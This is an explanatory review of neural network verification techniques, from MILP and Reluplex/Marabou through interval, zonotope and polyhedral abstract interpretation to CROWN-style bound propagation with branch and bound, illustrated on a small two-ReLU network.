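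In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and the solver can maximise y. It usually starts with an easier problem in which each a may take any value between 0 and 1. The answer can be too high but never too low. Here it is 3, which is too high to prove the claim. The solver then has to fix the binary variables to bring the answer down to the true maximum of 2. The limits −100 and 100 would also be correct, but the first answer would then be 101. Solvers therefore benefit from computing tight limits before they start the search.

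### The cost in the worst case

Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations. That is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Many combinations never occur. For example, in a network with two inputs, each first-layer ReLU switches along a straight line, and ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations occur. But the solver still has to find out which ones occur, and the number that occur grows quickly with the number of inputs. An image has hundreds of inputs.

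No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them could be used to solve them all in polynomial time, but nobody has found one. Verification is in NP because, once we are given the right combination of on and off neurons, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can solve those in polynomial time.

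Bollig proves that it is among the hardest by turning a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses with three members each, such as (X1 or X2 or X3), and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

```
1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
```

The result is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x instead of x. Adding the results for k clauses gives k only when every clause holds. The network's inputs can be any real numbers, however, so Bollig adds a second output for each variable:

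```
ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5
```

This is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Any algorithm that determines whether the network ever outputs k together with all these zeros can therefore solve 3SAT.

This result concerns the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which belongs to the class coNP. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every true property. Bollig shows that linear programming answers the same kind of question in polynomial time if the network has no ReLUs.

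### Automata over infinite words

The methods so far decide whether an input with certain properties exists. Bollig's logic also contains statements such as "for every y there is an x with N(x) = y", so he needs a different proof that an algorithm can decide every statement in the logic for ReLU networks. He first replaces each network with linear constraints much like those above, which leaves only statements of linear real arithmetic to decide.

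He writes a real number as an infinite string consisting of a sign, binary digits, a point and infinitely many more digits. The number 6.5 can be written as +110•1000... or +110•0111..., just as 1 can be written as 0.999... in decimal. Several numbers form the rows of a table with their points aligned, and a Büchi automaton reads the table column by column. The automaton has finitely many states and accepts an input if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often while reading it.

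Bollig builds such automata for the basic relations, including equality, "at most" and addition, where the automaton keeps track of the carried digits. He then combines them to match the structure of the statement. For "or", the new automaton accepts exactly the tables that at least one of the two parts accepts. For "not", it accepts exactly the tables the original rejects. For "there is an x", he deletes the row for x, so that the new automaton accepts a table if the original would accept it with some number in the missing row. After he has treated all the variables this way, the statement is true exactly when the final automaton accepts something, which an algorithm can check in time proportional to the automaton's size. The statement "there are x1 and x2 in the square with y above 2.5" is false for the small network, so its automaton would accept nothing.

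The main drawback is the size of the automata, because deleting rows and negating can together make an automaton exponentially larger. Bollig cites results that limit this growth and suggests that the approach may still run well in practice. However, his notes use automata mainly to show that the question is decidable. For the simpler statements that most specifications need, he points readers to SMT solvers.

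### From Reluplex to Marabou

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017 on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The team checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and others on only one. One property concerned a slow and distant intruder. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking more than two and a half hours on average, and timed out on the other four. These networks are tiny by today's standards, but general-purpose solvers struggled with them.

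Four years later, Albarghouthi put the limit of constraint-based methods at around a hundred thousand ReLUs, citing work by Tjeng and colleagues on mixed-integer programming. Tsao, by contrast, calls the mixed-integer model "only applicable for very small instances". The two judgements are easier to reconcile if we count only unstable ReLUs. A large network with very few of them leaves few cases to examine, so it can be easier to verify than a much smaller network with many. Albarghouthi notes that developers can train networks so that nearly every ReLU is stable.

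*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading verifiers can now handle robustness properties of networks with more than a million neurons. The most effective tools combine case splitting with linear bounds on the neurons, a combination that Part 2 of Albarghouthi's book does not teach. His account of Reluplex still explains well why splitting takes so much computation, but it does not describe the fastest current tools.

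Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. In the July 2026 tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac describes its input as a list of variables with bounds, a matrix of linear equations and a list of activation constraints. His example network, which has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output, becomes 12 variables and seven equations. Three of the variables each equal one ReLU's output minus its input. The query looks for an input that makes the network's output −1. That output is the sum of one ReLU's output and twice another's, so it can't be negative, and Marabou can rule out the query from the bounds alone.

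For harder queries, Marabou first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, that branch of the search ends. If the values also satisfy the activation constraints, they form a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou splits the query and continues with the parts. The search tree can have about 2^n branches, so Marabou delays splits and uses rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split next. It also computes limits on each neuron's value from the neurons in earlier layers.

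These limits help even on the small network. Both z1 and z2 are at most 2, so r1 and r2 are too. If the first ReLU is off, then y = r2 is at most 2, and the solver can close that branch without splitting on the second ReLU. It then needs three branches instead of four. The limits alone allow y to reach 4, so they prove the claim only when combined with the search.

Isac lists applications to robot navigation, congestion control in computer networks and wildfire detection. Marabou can divide a query among several processors. It reads the network from one file and the property from another. The property file uses the VNN-LIB format, which is undergoing a major revision to version 2.0.

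### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

"Exact" in these methods means exact over the real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Software libraries choose different orders for speed, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

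Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. In the second calculation, the denominator passes 16, where the gaps between neighbouring 32-bit numbers double. The computer rounds the denominator up, which makes the result too small. A correct proof that SoftSign is monotonic over the real numbers would therefore not hold for the program.

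Rounding would not invalidate the claim about the small network, because it would change y by less than a millionth and the maximum of 2 is far below the limit of 2.5. Rounding matters more when a proof leaves almost no margin, for example when an input gives two labels nearly equal scores. An attacker who knows how the computer rounds can look for such inputs.

The solver can also make rounding errors. Simplex could avoid them by using exact fractions, but the numerators and denominators can become enormous after many pivots. Reluplex therefore uses floating-point numbers and tracks the accumulated error. This protects the proof about the real-valued function, but the proof still doesn't cover the deployed program.

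One remedy is to encode every bit of the computation. Albarghouthi mentions solvers that can do this, but says machine arithmetic takes more computation to solve than real arithmetic. Another remedy is to treat the network as an ordinary program, usually in C, and apply tools developed for software. These tools account for number formats and rounding, which the usual file formats for networks largely omit.

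Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, which ranged from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdicts because they had either built the programs to have them or checked them by other means, such as testing every possible input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

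The results barely improved when the researchers supplied explicit code for functions such as tanh, whose exact behaviour the C standard leaves to each implementation. The tools got much better between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The new version has been part of the annual software verification competition since the competition's 2026 edition. For now, users can get proofs about large networks only in idealised form, and the tools that check real programs give unreliable answers even for small ones.

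### Checkable proofs

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. A user can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if a verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust thousands of lines of code. A verifier can reduce the need for this trust by producing a proof that a much simpler program can check.

The table for the small network is close to such a proof. In the first case, multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. For each case, the verifier only has to record which inequalities to combine and what to multiply them by. The checker repeats this arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every combination of on and off. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the proof. It can use exact fractions even if the solver used floating-point numbers, so it would detect a proof that the solver's rounding had made wrong. It would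 not detect rounding in the deployed network.

The proof can be very large because it needs an entry for every branch that the solver closed. Marabou has an option to produce proofs when it finds no counterexample. According to Isac's tutorial, this option does not work with the mode that divides a query among several processors, so users who want a proof have to give up some speed.

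## Propagating sets of inputs: intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra

Part 3 of Albarghouthi's book teaches a method that passes the whole set of inputs through the network once, step by step, and then checks the set that comes out. This is much faster than examining the network case by case, as a constraint solver may have to, but it over-approximates the outputs, so the method is incomplete. It comes from abstract interpretation, the theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977.

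### Abstract transformers and soundness

Suppose we want to apply f(x) = x + 1 to every number from 0 to 10. A computer cannot try them one at a time, but it can add 1 to both ends of the interval [0, 10] and return [1, 11]. Albarghouthi calls such a rule an abstract transformer. It takes a simple shape representing a set of inputs and returns one representing a set of outputs. The family of permitted shapes, here the intervals, is the abstract domain.

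An abstract transformer is sound if its result contains every output that the function produces on the given inputs. For addition, the interval rule is:

```
[l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′]
```

If x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [l′, u′], then l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′. Adding these inequalities gives l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′. This proves that x + y lies in the computed interval.

Subtraction and negative numbers need more care. On one of his slides, Tsao subtracts [2, 4] from [−3, 5] by subtracting lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end, which gives [−5, 1]. This is unsound, since 5 − 2 = 3 lies outside the result. The correct answer is [−7, 3]. Albarghouthi warns of the same mistake with multiplication. Multiplying [−1, 1] by [−3, −2] end by end gives "[3, −2]", which is not an interval, so his rule takes the smallest and largest of all four products of the ends.

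Sound transformers remain sound when we chain them. Any permitted input lies in the first shape, so its value after one step lies in the second shape, and so on to the output. A verifier therefore needs only one rule for each kind of step. It then compares the final shape with the postcondition. In *Formal Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Urban calls the two possible results "safe" and "alarm", and an alarm may be false.

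Goubault and Putot's *Set-based computation and abstract interpretation* also defines the opposite kind of approximation, a set that contains only values the function produces. Such a set could refute a claim. For the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), a proof that y takes every value from 0 to 2 would show that "y never exceeds 1.5" is false. Albarghouthi does not cover this kind of approximation.

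### Intervals

For an affine step, the interval rule multiplies each incoming interval by its weight, swaps the two ends if the weight is negative, and adds up the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends. That is sound for every function that never decreases, so the same rule covers the sigmoid. On the small network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the calculation is:

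```
z1 = x1 + x2             [−2, 2]
z2 = x1 − x2             [−2, 2]
r1 = ReLU(z1)            [0, 2]
r2 = ReLU(z2)            [0, 2]
y  = r1 + r2             [0, 4]
```

The upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, even though the true range of y is [0, 2]. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to equal 2, but the first needs x2 = 1 and the second needs x2 = −1. Intervals give the range of each value but not how the values depend on one another.

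Albarghouthi illustrates the problem with an "admittedly bizarre" network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1], the interval for −x is [−1, 0], and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1]. The interval rules for negation and addition are each as tight as interval rules can be. Singh and colleagues make the general point that chaining the best rule for each step need not give the best rule for the whole computation.

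Applying the rules takes very little computation, about twice as much as running the network once, and a graphics processor can handle all the neurons in a layer at the same time.

A box fits an l2 neighbourhood very loosely. The tightest box around a ball of radius 1 allows every coordinate to change by up to 1 at the same time. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the corners of that box are at l2 distance 28 from the centre. A verifier that starts from this box has to prove a far stronger property than the user asked for.

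### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, called generators, each ranging from −1 to 1. The inputs of the small network are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, where ε1 and ε2 are generators. (They are unrelated to the distance ε in a robustness property.) Affine steps apply directly to these expressions, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. The range of an expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which is again [−2, 2] for both z1 and z2.

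Zonotopes lose no precision in affine steps because variables can share noise symbols. For example, if x = 0.5 + 0.5ε1, then −x = −0.5 − 0.5ε1, and their sum is exactly 0.

Zonotopes also make it easier to compare two outputs. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network's two scores are 2 + ε1 and 4 + ε1 + ε2. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so the intervals alone don't prove that the second score is always higher. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives 2 + ε2, which lies in [1, 3], so the second score is always higher.

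A stable ReLU is simple too, because the expression either passes through unchanged or becomes 0. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the graph has a bend, which no zonotope can follow exactly. The rule encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines:

```
λz  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  λz + h
```

The lower line is valid for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line only has to reach the graph at the two ends, because the graph bends upwards between them. At z = l, this requires h ≥ −λl, and at z = u, it requires h ≥ u(1 − λ). A steeper slope raises the first requirement and lowers the second, so h is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l). A new generator then covers the height of the band:

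```
ReLU(z)  →  λz + η + η·ε_new,    where  η = u(1 − λ)/2
```

On the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5:

```
r1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3
r2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4
y  = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4
```

The ε2 terms cancel, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound worsens from 0 to −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. The band has less area than the box that intervals use, but it dips below zero where z is negative, so neither shape contains the other.

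Tsao's lecture has a good example of the same trade-off. He asks whether the output of a small network is always at least 0.5. Intervals give [0.44, 1.08], which is too loose to prove this. Zonotopes give [0.544, 1.145], which proves it but has a worse upper bound. The true range is [0.64, 1.08]. Both results are sound, so their intersection is too, and a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end. For the small network in the earlier example, this gives [0, 3].

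Zonotopes take more memory and time because every expression has a coefficient for each generator, and every unstable neuron adds a generator. An MNIST network with 1,000 unstable neurons could have 1,784 coefficients for each later neuron. Albarghouthi advises removing some generators during propagation, but does not explain how to do so without losing soundness.

### Polyhedra and the triangle relaxation

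A zonotope cannot fit the ReLU closely because its faces come in parallel pairs. Albarghouthi's third domain keeps the expressions with generators but removes this restriction by replacing the fixed limits of −1 and 1 with any set of linear inequalities that bounds each generator above and below. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University describe the difference geometrically, with zonotopes as affine images of boxes and the third domain's shapes as affine images of general polytopes.

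For an unstable ReLU, the rule adds a new generator r with three constraints:

```
r ≥ 0
r ≥ z
r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
```

These constraints, known as the triangle relaxation, enclose a triangle in a plot of r against z. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. For z between −2 and 2, it has an area of 2, compared with 4 for the zonotope's parallelogram and 8 for the interval box.

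Finding the range of a value in a polyhedron requires solving two linear programs, one to minimise the value and one to maximise it, rather than just adding coefficients. On the small network, the upper constraints are r1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and r2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The lower bound is 0 because neither r1 nor r2 can be negative. The solver can reach 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 by setting r1 = r2 = 1.5, although both ReLUs return 1 there.

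| Domain | Range of y | Shape around an unstable ReLU | Work for each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | Box | Two sums over the incoming values |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | Parallelogram | One sum for the centre and one for every generator |
| Polyhedra with the triangle rule | [0, 3] | Triangle | Up to two linear programs |
| True range | [0, 2] | – | – |

None of the three domains proves that y never exceeds 2.5, which the solver-based methods proved by examining four cases. A large network needs many linear programs, and the later ones contain the constraints from all the earlier layers. DeepPoly and CROWN avoid most of this work by using simpler linear bounds.

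Students who implement the polyhedron chapter should watch out for a slip in the book's robustness check. To show that the correct label y always scores higher than another label j, Albarghouthi asks the solver whether the constraints have a solution in which y scores higher. Such a solution shows only that y scores higher somewhere in the polyhedron. The solver should instead look for a solution in which j scores at least as high as y, and the proof succeeds if there is none.

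### How the error grows with depth

Each layer starts from the approximate result of the layer before, so errors add up and often multiply. A slide by Lemesle, of the French research agency CEA, demonstrates this for intervals, using a network with three affine layers and no ReLUs. For inputs in [0, 1], the intervals are up to 3 wide after the first layer and up to 5.5 after the second, and the output interval is [−4.5, 6], which is 10.5 wide. Substituting each layer's expressions into the next shows that the output is 1.5·x2, so its true range is [0, 1.5].

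The growth can be exponential. If we apply the first layer of the small network twice, without ReLUs, we get 2·x1 and 2·x2. Both lie in [−2, 2], but interval propagation gives [−4, 4]. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the computed one, so after ten layers the computed range is 32 times as wide as the true range.

Zonotopes and polyhedra introduce errors only at unstable ReLUs, so they handle both examples exactly. Errors at one layer still make the next layer's errors larger, because the parallelogram and the triangle both depend on the limits l and u. If both limits are twice as far from zero as they should be, the shape is twice as tall. Singh and colleagues note that in their example, interval arithmetic gives the tightest possible limits after the first affine layer but not after later ones.

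Loose limits can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose we add one more neuron to the small network, w = ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, w is always 0. But all three domains allow y to exceed 2.5, so they treat the new neuron as unstable and approximate it. Intervals give [0, 1.5] for w, zonotopes about [−0.44, 0.5] and polyhedra [0, 0.5]. A later layer that multiplies w by a large weight would amplify this error.

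How quickly this happens depends on the weights as well as the number of layers. Singh and colleagues point out that a domain may prove a property of a large network and fail on a smaller one. Networks trained with interval bounds are also much easier to verify with intervals.

### The 2025 monograph and the lecture slides

Singh and colleagues cover the same shapes with more theory and use different names for some of them. They call Albarghouthi's polyhedra with the triangle rule "star sets" and reserve "polyhedra" for a domain that can keep any linear inequality between neurons and uses the best possible rule for each ReLU. This domain needs more computation, and the amount can grow exponentially. Urban instead presents an exact method that cuts a star set in two at each unstable ReLU and keeps both pieces. On the small network, this would give the true range [0, 2] from at most four pieces,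 one for each case in the solver's search.

The monograph works through four domains on one example and lists nine more. Some of these fill gaps in Albarghouthi's account. Multi-norm zonotopes, for example, add generators whose combined length is limited, so they can represent an l2 ball exactly. Tropical polyhedra are exact for ReLUs but lose precision on affine steps, which is the reverse of the usual difficulty. The monograph also explains that older domains from program analysis, such as octagons, have not proved useful for networks because they take more computation than boxes and are no more precise on affine steps.

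The worked example is meant to show why a verifier needs more than intervals, but it is less convincing than it looks. Its first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, as in the small network, but with x1 in [0, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.7]. If r1 and r2 are the results of the two ReLUs, the outputs are:

```
o0 = r1 + r2 + 0.5
o1 = 2·r1 − r2 − 1
```

The task is to prove that o0 always exceeds o1. Interval analysis fails because the output intervals, [0.6, 2.3] for o0 and [−1.3, 1.6] for o1, overlap. Subtracting o1 from o0 using zonotopes gives a difference of at least 0.11.

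Intervals can do the same if we subtract the two formulas before computing any ranges. The difference is −r1 + 2·r2 + 1.5. Since r1 is at most 1.3 and r2 is at least 0, the difference is at least 0.2, which is a better bound than the zonotope's and also the true minimum. The example therefore shows how much depends on the way a verifier checks the postcondition. (The authors also write that intervals would succeed by comparing the two outputs separately if the inputs could change by only 0.15 instead of 0.3. By their own rules, the change has to be below about 0.133.)

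Lecture courses mostly cover fewer of these domains. The outline from the University of Pennsylvania (2024) lists boxes and zonotopes after Reluplex, and some of its material is credited to the University of Illinois. Tsao also stops at zonotopes. His slides are useful alongside Albarghouthi's book because he works through one network in both domains and shows every intermediate result, whereas the book mostly illustrates one rule at a time.

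### What the book loses without lattice theory

The Cousots' theory arranges the shapes of a domain in a lattice. This is an ordered set in which any two elements have a join, the smallest element that contains both, and a meet, the largest element contained in both. The join of the intervals [0, 1] and [3, 4] is [0, 4]. Albarghouthi leaves lattices out because he only wants to analyse neural networks, but he acknowledges that they make it easy to construct the most precise transformer for any operation.

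The University of Illinois' *Advanced Topics in Programming Systems* (2022) took an intermediate approach. Students learned the box domain first, then had a lecture on the general theory, including fixpoints, before moving on to zonotopes and DeepPoly. An analysis needs fixpoints for loops whose number of iterations is not known in advance. An ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so Albarghouthi's readers can manage without fixpoints. In *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Urban reaches neural networks in lesson 12 of her Paris course.

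The omission matters little for zonotopes. The classical way to find the best transformer is to apply the exact function to every point in a shape and take the smallest shape in the domain that contains the results. For a single ReLU with intervals, this gives the rule above and proves that no sound rule is tighter. But there is often no smallest zonotope. Albarghouthi observes that there is none around a circle, and Singh and colleagues show that an unstable ReLU has no best zonotope rule. If it had one, we could find it by intersecting the results of all the sound rules, but the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope. Most domains for neural networks have the same problem, so the monograph requires only that each rule be sound.

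Readers lose more with polyhedra, where joins do exist. Albarghouthi finds the triangle by looking at a plot. A student who knew about joins could derive it, because it is the join of the two cases "z ≤ 0 and r = 0" and "z ≥ 0 and r = z". The student would also notice that the result depends on which variables we keep. The triangle relates r1 only to z1. If we keep x1 and x2 as well, the join of the two cases includes a further constraint for each neuron:

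```
r1 ≤ 1 + x2
r2 ≤ 1 − x2
```

The first constraint, r1 ≤ 1 + x2, holds when the ReLU is off because r1 = 0 and 1 + x2 is never negative. It holds when the ReLU is on because r1 = x1 + x2 and x1 is at most 1. The second constraint follows in the same way, with −x2 in place of x2. Adding the two constraints gives y ≤ 2, which proves the claim without splitting any ReLU.

Albarghouthi's polyhedra can express both constraints, but his ReLU rule does not produce them. He calls that rule the most precise one for ReLU, which is true only when relating a single neuron's output to its input. The rule that does produce them takes far more computation on larger networks, because the number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of values that feed into a neuron.

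## Linear bound propagation and branch and bound

The fastest verifiers combine case splitting with linear bounds on the neurons. Albarghouthi's book leaves this combination to research papers, so students who want an explanation need slides and tutorials.

### Two lines for each ReLU

Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN encloses every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are:

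```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u(z − l)/(u − l),    for any α from 0 to 1
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so it is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The triangle has two lower edges, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, which CROWN replaces with a single line through the origin. The enclosed area is larger than the triangle, but because there is only one line on each side, a computer can substitute formulas into each other instead of solving linear programs.

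Some slopes give better bounds than others. The vertical gap between the lines is −αl at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u, so the area between them is:

```
(u − l) · (−α·l + (1 − α)·u) / 2
```

This is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l, and at α = 0 if u is less than −l. CROWN uses this rule to choose a slope for each neuron. Fast-Lin, an older method, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l), which gives the same band as the zonotope rule. Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN, because CROWN's general theory accepts any valid pair of lines. The theory also covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and it can use quadratic curves instead of lines.

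*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives the same formula, but with u + l in the denominator of the upper line. This is a misprint for u − l. In the small network, where l = −2 and u = 2, it would mean dividing by zero.

### Substituting backwards

CROWN starts at the output and replaces each value with an expression in the values of the layer before, until only the inputs remain. For the upper bound on y in the small network, the steps are:

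```
y  = r1 + r2
   ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)           upper lines
   = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2     affine step
   = x1 + 2
   ≤ 3                                     since x1 ≤ 1
```

The x2 terms cancel because the calculation keeps the formulas for z1 and z2 until the end. Interval propagation discards these formulas after the first layer and gets a bound of 4. A bound of 3 is still too high to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

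The lower bound depends on the slopes. With α = 0 for both neurons, y ≥ 0, which is exact. With α = 1 for both, y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at least −2. The area rule does not determine which slope to use here, because both give the same area when u = −l.

When a ReLU has a negative coefficient, its two lines swap roles. To bound r1 − r2 from above, we need the upper line for r1 and the lower line for r2:

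```
r1 − r2  ≤  0.5·z1 + 1 − α·z2
```

The right-hand side is at most 2, the true maximum, when α = 0, but it can reach 3 when α = 1. The rule for a lower bound is the reverse, with lower lines for positive coefficients and upper lines for negative ones. Zhang (2021), *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, has the most detailed walk-through, but one slide has this rule backwards. A student who followed it would get x1 + 2 as a "lower" bound on y and conclude that y is at least 1, although y is 0 at the centre of the square.

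The last step maximizes a linear expression over the input set. For a box, each input is set to whichever end of its interval makes the expression largest. For an l2 ball, the maximum is the value at the centre plus the radius times the length of the coefficient vector, so CROWN doesn't need to enclose the ball in a box first. If the expression has 784 coefficients of 1, its maximum over a ball of radius 1 is 28 above the value at the centre, compared with 784 above it for the box around the ball.

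In a deeper network, each hidden layer needs its own pass back to the input, because the lines for a layer depend on that layer's limits l and u. The work therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. For the extra neuron w = ReLU(y − 2.5) from the comparison of domains, the first pass bounds its input between −2.5 and 0.5. The upper line for w is then (y − 2.5 + 2.5)/6, or y/6, and substituting backwards gives w ≤ (x1 + 2)/6 ≤ 0.5.

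Once the limits are known, a pass takes about as long as backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Zhang points out that the two calculations are closely related, since CROWN's coefficients become the gradient if the input set shrinks to a single point. Both calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Zhang estimates that bound propagation is about 100 times as fast as linear programming, which is itself about 100 times as fast as mixed-integer programming.

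### DeepPoly and CROWN

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019, a year after CROWN. They described it as an abstract domain, but it bounds each ReLU with the same kind of upper and lower line as CROWN. Students at ETH Zurich learn the method as DeepPoly and Everett's students learn it as CROWN, so the two courses can look more different than they are.

*Bound Propagation Approaches*, a chapter of the open online guide, explains the remaining difference, which is that DeepPoly updates its bounds at each layer on the way back, whereas CROWN substitutes all the way to the input. In the small network, we could stop at 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2 and insert the limits of z1 and z2, which gives 4. Continuing to the input gives 3, and a verifier can keep the better bound. According to the guide, updating at each layer can help when one non-linear layer directly follows another.

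The guide also states as a theorem that DeepPoly's bounds are always at least as tight as those from zonotopes, but later in the same chapter it says that nobody has proved any such ranking. A small change to our example disproves the theorem. If we add 0.1 to both z1 and z2, their limits become −1.9 and 2.1, and the area rule chooses α = 1. The lower bound on y is then −1.8, while zonotopes give about −0.95. The guide's argument relies on general polyhedra being able to describe every zonotope. But DeepPoly keeps only two lines per neuron, and the line that minimizes the area need not give the best bound on the output.

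### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a verifier can try different slopes and keep the best result. α-CROWN does this by computing the gradient of the final bound with respect to the slopes and improving them step by step, much as training improves weights. The search can stop at any time because every intermediate result is a valid bound.

The small network shows why neither 0 nor 1 is always the best choice. Its output is never less than x1, and CROWN can try to prove this by bounding y − x1 from below:

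```
y − x1  ≥  α1·z1 + α2·z2 − x1
        =  (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2
```

If each slope is 0 or 1, the lowest value over the square is always −1, which proves nothing useful. Starting from α1 = α2 = 1, the gradient lowers both slopes together. At 0.75 the bound has improved to −0.5, and at 0.5 both coefficients vanish, so y − x1 ≥ 0 and the proof is complete. (Fast-Lin's fixed slope happens to be 0.5 here, so it would succeed at once.)

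In a deeper network, α-CROWN can use the same method to tighten the limits of the hidden neurons, which improves the lines in later layers. But optimising the slopes does not help prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients in that calculation, so only the upper lines matter, and these contain no α.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard algorithm with a queue of subproblems:

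1. Take a subproblem from the queue and compute a bound for it.
2. If the bound proves the claim, close the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and add two new subproblems to the queue, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is negative.
4. Stop with a proof when the queue is empty.

In practice, a verifier also looks for counterexamples and stops as soon as it finds one.

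For the small network, the bound at the root is 3, so the verifier splits on z1. If z1 is at most 0, then r1 = 0 and only r2 remains:

```
y  =  r2  ≤  0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1  ≤  2
```

This case is closed without a split on z2. If z1 is at least 0, then r1 = x1 + x2 and the bound is:

```
y  ≤  (x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1  =  1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1  ≤  3
```

The verifier therefore splits this case on z2. Both parts are now linear, with the same bound of 2 as in the exact proof:

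| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | Closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | Closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | Closed |

For five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. They found that a split can occasionally make α-CROWN's bound worse, because the search for good slopes starts again and may find different ones. This was rare, so they developed a method that assumes bounds nearly always improve along a branch. The method splits several neurons at once, then goes back to find where the bound first became good enough. It reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

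### β-CROWN: using the split constraints

Plain CROWN uses a split to make one ReLU linear but then drops the condition on z and evaluates the final expression over the whole input box. The proof above succeeds anyway, but dropping the condition makes the method incomplete.

Plain CROWN cannot prove the earlier claim that y is never less than x1, even after splitting every neuron, although the claim is true. If both ReLUs are off, y − x1 = −x1, which has a minimum of −1 over the square, at x1 = 1. But both ReLUs can be off only when x1 is at most 0, and plain CROWN does not use this condition. The other three combinations of on and off also give a bound of −1. The pseudocode by Ren and colleagues returns "false" if the bound is still negative when no neuron is left to split, so it would wrongly reject the claim here unless the bounding method took the split conditions into account.

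β-CROWN adds these conditions to the expression with adjustable weights, β1 and β2, which must not be negative. If both ReLUs are off, z1 and z2 are at most 0, so adding multiples of them can only lower the expression:

```
−x1  ≥  −x1 + β1·z1 + β2·z2
     =  (β1 + β2 − 1)·x1 + (β1 − β2)·x2
```

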